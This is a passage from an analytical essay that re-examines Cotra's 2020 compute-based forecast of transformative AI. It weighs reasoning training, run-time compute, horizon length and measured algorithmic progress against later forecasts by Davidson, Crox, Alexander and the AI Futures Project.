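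Claude 3.7 Sonnet works with or without extended thinking, so the gain can be split between reasoning training and longer thinking. The two contributed roughly equally. If their effects multiply to 10, each accounts for a factor of about three. A forecaster who counts the full tenfold gain as a saving in training compute therefore credits training with the gain from longer thinking, which takes extra compute each time the model runs.

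### Computation spent at run time

OpenAI's work on fluid flow shows how much compute AI models can use after training. On 8 September 2026, the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours ("Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026). If each agent used 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Cotra's central figure for a human brain, those 880,000 agent-hours took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, thirty times as much as AlphaStar's whole training run. The true figure could be far from this, but the calculation for transformative AI would leave it out regardless, because the requirement counts only training compute.

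Cotra's numbers made it reasonable to leave out the computation needed to run trained models. A billion copies of her brain-speed model, each using 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, would use about 3 × 10³² FLOP in a year, only 1% of the median training requirement for the medium-horizon anchor. But she left out the possibility of using more computation to run a model to make up for less training.

Suppose 15 times as much thinking is worth three times as much training, which is roughly what Epoch AI's figures for Claude imply. Let T be the compute needed to train the model and U the compute needed to run it for all its users. Tripling the training takes an extra 2T, while thinking 15 times longer takes an extra 14U. Longer thinking therefore takes less compute whenever U is less than a seventh of T. In Cotra's example, running a billion copies takes a hundredth of T, so developers would choose longer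 thinking, and her training requirement is too high by a factor of about three. At the forecast's pace for the 2030s, that makes its date about a year too late.

The exchange rate might be quite different for a much larger model or a harder task. The comparison also assumes that everyone needs the extra thinking. The extra thinking is clearly worth the compute when the goal is to prove one theorem. But a model that answers routine questions all day can soon use more compute than its training did, and more training then becomes the better use of compute. Cotra described two ways a model could be transformative, by replacing workers across the economy or by speeding up research and development. Run-time computation probably matters more for the second, because a discovery that takes a lot of compute to make can be used many times.

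Reasoning training also makes the size of the largest training run a poorer guide to progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the stages after pretraining and applied them to a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5.

Forecasters disagree about whether to count reasoning training as algorithmic progress. In the discussion under *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60% per year*, one participant said that reasoning training inflates measured algorithmic progress. Another replied that it is algorithmic progress, just as the transformer was, but conceded that comparing models that think for different lengths of time might be improper. Both points are right, and a measure that included the compute for both training and running a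 model would address them, but Cotra's requirement includes only training compute.

### A shorter horizon instead of a lower cost

Reasoning training could also enter the forecast by shortening the effective horizon, which would have a much larger effect than a tenfold saving. Moving from the medium-horizon median to the short-horizon one lowers the requirement 3,000-fold. At 1.4 doublings of effective compute a year, that brings the date forward by about eight years, compared with about two and a half years for a tenfold saving.

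Reasoning training seems at first to lengthen the horizon, because the model gets its reward only at the end of its reasoning, while pretraining gives it feedback on every token. Khatri and colleagues allowed 12,288 tokens of reasoning. At Cotra's rate of about three tokens per subjective second, that is more than an hour, well inside her medium band, which begins at 17 minutes.

But her formula assumes that a model needs an enormous number of samples at its horizon. For the 14-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues trained, it gives

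1,700 × (1.4 × 10¹⁰)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ samples

Their main run used 512 problems, 16 attempts at each and 200 updates, or about 1.6 million attempts, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of what the formula requires. Pretraining had already taught the model most of what it needed, using very short samples, and relatively few long ones were enough to improve its reasoning. Reasoning training also added little computation. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek added 3.75% to the computation used in pretraining. If computation is proportional to experience, this raises the average horizon of the whole process by less than 4%.

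Cotra expected to see this result if short-horizon training accounts for most of the training compute, but she could not tell in 2020 whether it does. The result therefore justifies moving some weight from the medium and long horizons to the short one. This shift fits the evidence better than applying the same discount to every anchor.

It is harder to say how much weight to move, but moving all the medium-horizon weight on this evidence would go too far. Cotra's case for long horizons was about learning unfamiliar skills over months, as a new employee does, and a better score on mathematics problems does not show that a model can do this. Reasoning training also works best where a program can check the answer. METR found that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

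### A kink or a new paradigm

In a 2026 retrospective published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats the change in time horizons around 2024 as one of two "kinks" in the history of AI. He found it interesting, but not the "paradigm-busting insight" that he had taken Yudkowsky to be predicting. He adds that Cotra was not measuring the quantity that changed, and that the kink was probably too small to matter in a forecast that spans many orders of magnitude.

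The strongest contrary view comes from Epoch AI, which called reasoning training "more of a general paradigm shift" than earlier improvements made after pretraining. Its later finding that reasoning models follow a steeper trend strengthens this view, because the gap between the two trends keeps growing. If METR's post-2024 rate had applied from the start of 2024 until April 2026, models would have reached tasks about 35 times as long as on the older trend, which would have needed almost three more years to reach that length.

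Three years is a lot for anyone planning around AI, but small in a forecast whose median was three decades away. Alexander is therefore right about the size of the change so far. His point that Cotra was not measuring this quantity is less reassuring, since a forecast can also miss a real paradigm shift by measuring the wrong thing. Judged from 2020, the five candidate boundaries give these answers:

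| Rule for steady progress | Does reasoning training qualify? |
|---|---|
| It has a finite gain over the old method | Yes on most benchmarks, at about tenfold, but perhaps not on problems that the original model would never solve |
| Its gain is the same at every scale | Unknown for training, and it grows with the time a model spends thinking |
| Past trends predicted it | Not on METR's measure, where the doubling time fell from 196 days to 89 |
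| A good team could have built it within a few years | Yes, since o1 and DeepSeek-R1 appeared four to five years later |
| It descends from existing methods and tools | Yes, since Cotra had described most of its ingredients |

Cotra's allowance of two to five years ends in 2025, so both models arrived just inside it. Under her rule, reasoning training counts as a 2020 method, and its benefits belong in the 2020 requirement. As with the Chinchilla balance, a forecaster who includes them in that requirement should not count them again as algorithmic progress.

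## What the record since 2020 shows

Reasoning training is one of many changes since 2020, and the forecast's dates depend on their combined effect. The fullest check of that effect starts with Davidson's (2023) successor to Cotra's model. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson kept Cotra's distribution over training requirements, added a simulation of how AI speeds up research, and got a median of 2043, ten years earlier than her model's.

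In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Scott Alexander then applied the comparison to Cotra's report in a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. He concluded that Cotra had got most things right, but that her estimate of algorithmic progress was so far off that it made her forecast about twenty years too late.

### Forecast and measured growth

The two versions of the comparison give slightly different figures:

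| Growth factor per year | Davidson's model, per Crox | Measured, per Crox | Both forecasts, per Alexander | Measured, per Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | 1.9 | 4–5 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.5 | about 12 | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The 1.9 and 2.8 come from dividing forecast effective compute by forecast algorithmic progress. In Alexander's version, 3.6 is both the forecast growth of effective compute and the measured growth of physical computation. The match is a coincidence, and anyone who confuses the two quantities will think the forecast was correct.

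Estimates of physical growth also depend on the method of measurement. Crox notes that multiplying Epoch AI's figures for spending and chip prices gives less growth in training computation than Epoch AI estimates directly. Alexander counts longer training runs as a separate factor, which Cotra and Davidson had left out. Epoch AI estimates the trend in run length from 38 models released after 2020.

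Cotra expected spending to grow much faster before 2025 than afterwards, so a single yearly figure doesn't describe her forecast well. She had spending rise from AlphaStar's $1 million in 2019 to $1 billion in 2025, or 3.2-fold a year. Cheaper chips raise that to 4.2-fold yearly growth in physical computation, which is close to what happened. Her forecast implied an algorithmic gain of three- to sixfold over the first five years, whereas a threefold gain each year compounds to about 240-fold. Alexander is therefore right, for the period on record, that the big discrepancy is in algorithms.

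Alexander also reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox changed the training requirement too:

| Change to Davidson's model | Year AI can automate the whole economy |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is Crox's average over several scenarios, most of which include both changes and some slowdown in growth. The new growth rates account for only about half of the shift. Davidson had expected an effect of roughly this size, writing that faster algorithmic progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

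For the second change, Crox guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them. If systems trained with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP could already automate 2.5% of tasks, full automation would take about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP instead of 10³⁶. Crox considered this change more debatable than the first.

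One of the systems behind the 2.5% was o1, so the lower requirement probably already includes some of the benefit of reasoning training. Crox also suggested that reasoning training might raise algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year. A forecaster who made both adjustments could easily count the same improvement twice.

### What the threefold rate includes

The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues' study of language models up to 2023. It includes gains from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and data. Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. The rate leaves out gains from reasoning training because it is based on how well models predict text.

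Cotra's halving covered only steady refinement from 2020 onwards, when transformers were already standard. The studies discussed earlier allow a closer comparison if their totals are converted into yearly rates:

| What the rate covers | Source | Gain per year | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady refinement, as forecast | Cotra | 1.3–1.4 | 24–36 |
| Progress from 2012 to 2023 without the transformer | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.2 | 41 |
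| All progress from 2012 to 2023 | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 11 |
| Model recipes from 2019 to 2025 | Patel and Han | 1.2 | 38 |
| The same recipes plus better data | Patel and Han | 1.9 | 13 |
| Language models up to 2023 | Ho and colleagues | 3 | 8 |

On these figures, Cotra's rate for refinement was about right, or even slightly too fast. Including gains from better data raises the rate since 2019 from 1.2 to 1.9 times a year. Epoch AI's rough tenfold gain from reasoning training, spread over the same six years, would raise it to 2.8. Multiplying results from such different tests is crude, but the product is close to the threefold annual rate that Cotra supposedly missed.

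Her framework already allowed for both additions, because the 2020 compute requirement assumes ample data and a few years of further research. If these gains count as part of that requirement, the steady halving she assumed was roughly correct and her estimate of the requirement was too high.

The main weakness of this argument is that Patel and Han used small training runs and fairly easy benchmarks. An improvement that mostly helps large models would have looked minor in their tests. DeepSeek-V3 is an example of how much such improvements might matter. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. (Some of the saving came from lower-precision arithmetic, which makes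 each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations.)

Alexander instead attributes the low estimate to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was an easy target on which researchers had already made the simple improvements, whereas the most advanced models still had a lot of room to improve. He says measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. If that is true, or if the gain depends on scale, there was no single correct rate to estimate. The threefold figure describes progress on particular tasks while developers were rapidly enlarging their training runs, and the rate could fall if they stopped enlarging them.

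### One wrong parameter or a wrong division

Correcting algorithmic progress alone would have changed Cotra's forecast little in the model she built, though Alexander writes that it would have brought the forecast very close. The model lets the medium-horizon anchor's requirement fall only a thousandfold, to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. The requirement reaches that floor in about 2040 if it halves every two years from 2020, and in 2026 if it falls threefold each year. On Cotra's assumptions about spending and chips, a developer can't afford 3 × 10³¹ FLOP until about 2045, so the median run becomes affordable in the same year either way.

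An early date also requires removing the cap. The same run then becomes affordable in about 2032, after a nearly millionfold gain in algorithms. Less than a thousandth of that gain had occurred by 2025, even at the full threefold rate. The rest is extrapolated and depends on researchers continuing to find improvements large enough to sustain the pace.

Correcting the forecast this way therefore takes two changes, and the second changes how it separates refinement from new methods. Cotra represented larger improvements by moving probability to another anchor. Removing the cap instead treats any future technique as part of the trend, which might well be a better way to forecast but is a different model from hers.

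The idea that she mis-estimated one parameter fits the record if algorithmic progress means every improvement in method, however it arose, but less well if the term is used as she defined it. On balance, the evidence favours the view that she drew the line between the rate of algorithmic progress and the compute requirement in the wrong place. She judged the two separately, and better data, shorter horizons and reasoning training could reduce the requirement without showing up in a historical rate for image classifiers.

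Alexander doubts that errors in the requirement mattered much. He argues that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the dates. He also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds but is not yet AGI. This argument confuses METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can do, with Cotra's horizon length, which describes training. Her short-horizon anchor has a median of 10³¹ FLOP, far more than any developer has used. Models trained mostly on next-word prediction can now do tasks lasting hours, which is evidence for that anchor.

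He has a better case that the choice of anchor matters less when progress is fast. Moving from one horizon band to the next takes about seven and a half years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but less than three if it grows 10.7-fold. A forecaster who puts a method on the wrong side of the boundary will therefore be off by fewer years at the faster rate.

The date AGI arrives will not settle which reading is right. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, by comparing computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second. Hans Moravec used the same method to predict 2010, then revised it to 2040. If AGI arrives before 2030, Kurzweil and Legg's forecast will have been more accurate than Cotra's, even though their method does not estimate what training requires.

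### Later forecasts

Well before Crox's comparison, Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040 and gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030. Her most important reason was that she now thought automating most of the work in AI research would be enough, whereas in 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost any remote job. If AI sped up that research tenfold, ten years of remaining work would take one year.

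This lower bar also weakened the case for long horizons. Cotra had seen no evidence that models could be trained, with little compute, to learn complex new skills as efficiently as people do, but she now thought the first transformative models might not need that ability. Programmers have published huge amounts of code, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas much of the thinking behind a biology experiment never appears in the paper.

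Cotra gave significant weight to a new anchor called "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. The original short-horizon anchor had an average horizon of about 32 subjective seconds, compared with about one second for a language model, so the new anchor needs about thirty times less computation. It allows for reinforcement learning after pretraining if that stage needs far less data. She thought the version with reinforcement learning was the most likely, two years before OpenAI previewed o1.

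She also found that she had underestimated the computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten. None of the changes she listed simply replaced her halving time with a faster measured one, though she did expect more investment and partly automated research to speed up progress. Most of her revision was to the requirement, and the yearly rates above also suggest that the larger error was there.

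The update has no separate term for a new paradigm and leaves the matter to judgement. Cotra had put 80% on scaled-up 2020 methods working, and she became modestly more confident because deep learning had not stalled in the two years since. She still expected AI to learn new skills much more efficiently eventually, perhaps through algorithms that replace gradient descent, but thought this would probably happen after simpler coding models had accelerated AI research. The new paradigm would then result from transformative AI, whereas the residual covers cases where transformative AI needs a new paradigm first.

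Commenters on Cotra's update questioned this order of events. One argued that automated search is well suited to small changes in architectures and training settings, but inventing a new learning algorithm is much more like ordinary science, where the options are harder to list and test. Another pointed out that many recent advances had combined fairly simple techniques with enormous computation, so automating the researchers would not remove the main constraint. These objections weaken the assumption that early automated researchers would quickly find a new method, though they don't show that one is necessary.

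Davidson handled new methods differently, by converting all algorithmic progress into effective compute. He assumed that developers would reach AGI by improving and scaling approaches "within the current ML paradigm", and that some amount of computation would have been enough to reach it with the ideas of 2020. In the model, each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, and progress speeds up as AI takes over research tasks. If AI did half the tasks, people could concentrate on the other half, at least doubling the research done each year.

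This simulation represents a paradigm discovered by automated researchers in the same way as a long series of small refinements, as additional doublings. That works if the new method has a finite gain over the old one and researchers find it at a rate related to their effort. It would be a problem if AI needed a new method before it could automate much research, because the simulation lets existing methods reach that stage with enough effective compute. Davidson adjusted by eye the final estimates of how fast AI would improve, partly to allow for sudden jumps that the model could not represent.

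The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, built its 2025 model around trends in what AI systems can do. The model relates effective compute to the length of task that AI can complete, and allows that length to grow faster than exponentially. It also represents researchers' labour, the compute available for experiments, and "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run. This model, too, includes new paradigms in its trends, so a new method would appear as faster growth in effective compute or as longer tasks for the same effective compute.

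One of its estimates treats the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, which shows how much the measure includes. At Alexander's rate of 10.7-fold a year, the increase over the 29 months between the two releases would have been about 300-fold. The gap suggests that forecasters mean different things by "effective compute", probably because they convert improvements after pretraining into computation in different ways.

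*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the project's later review of the group's scenario for rapid AI progress, found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The project also expected growth in training computation and in the number of human researchers to slow. With those adjustments, its model projected that AI would progress from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median for full automation of coding was 2029, while his colleague Eli's was in the early 2030s. Both used the same model, so their medians differ because they made different judgements about its settings and about what it leaves out.

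### Whether deep learning needs a successor

Alexander says AI has not yet had the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected. Scaling laws have mostly held, and one can still describe improvements as multiples of computation. Alexander credits Yudkowsky with expecting AGI before the 2050s, but thinks it will come early because deep learning worked, not because another paradigm replaced it.

Others still think that deep learning lacks something essential. One candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills and knowledge after training ends, as an employee does over months in a job. A language model can use the information in its context, but its parameters normally stay fixed until developers train it again. If transformative work depends on long experience, more of the same pretraining and reasoning training might not be enough.

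Cotra's 2022 update offers a useful test of how efficiently models learn new skills. A model that had trained on various video games and could then learn an unfamiliar one decently in a few hours would be stronger evidence than one that could follow a pattern after a few examples. So would a model that performed well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. She did not count following a pattern from a few examples, because a person who already knew the languages or facts involved would also need only seconds. Longer time horizons don't establish that a model learns efficiently, because it can complete a long task with skills it already has.

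However, AI may not need this ability to transform research. Cotra's lower bar requires only that AI automate most AI research, and much of that work is programming, which models can learn from existing code. The argument is weaker for work that depends on slow feedback or on judgement built up over years.

Agreement about trends has not removed this kind of disagreement before. Hadshar put tournament forecasters' expectations about hardware, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model and got a probability of about 35% for transformative AI by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters themselves gave 3.8%. Matching that figure by changing only the residual would mean raising it from 10% to about 90%. The superforecasters probably rejected other parts of the model too, especially its training requirements, but better measurements of algorithmic progress would not have closed a gap that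 large.

Continual learning could also arrive without settling who was right. In Crox's central scenario, researchers have probably found methods for it by the end of 2028, around when AI becomes able to automate all research. If ordinary language models do most of the research behind those methods, Alexander could call the result continued progress within deep learning, while a sceptic could answer that transformative AI had needed a new method.
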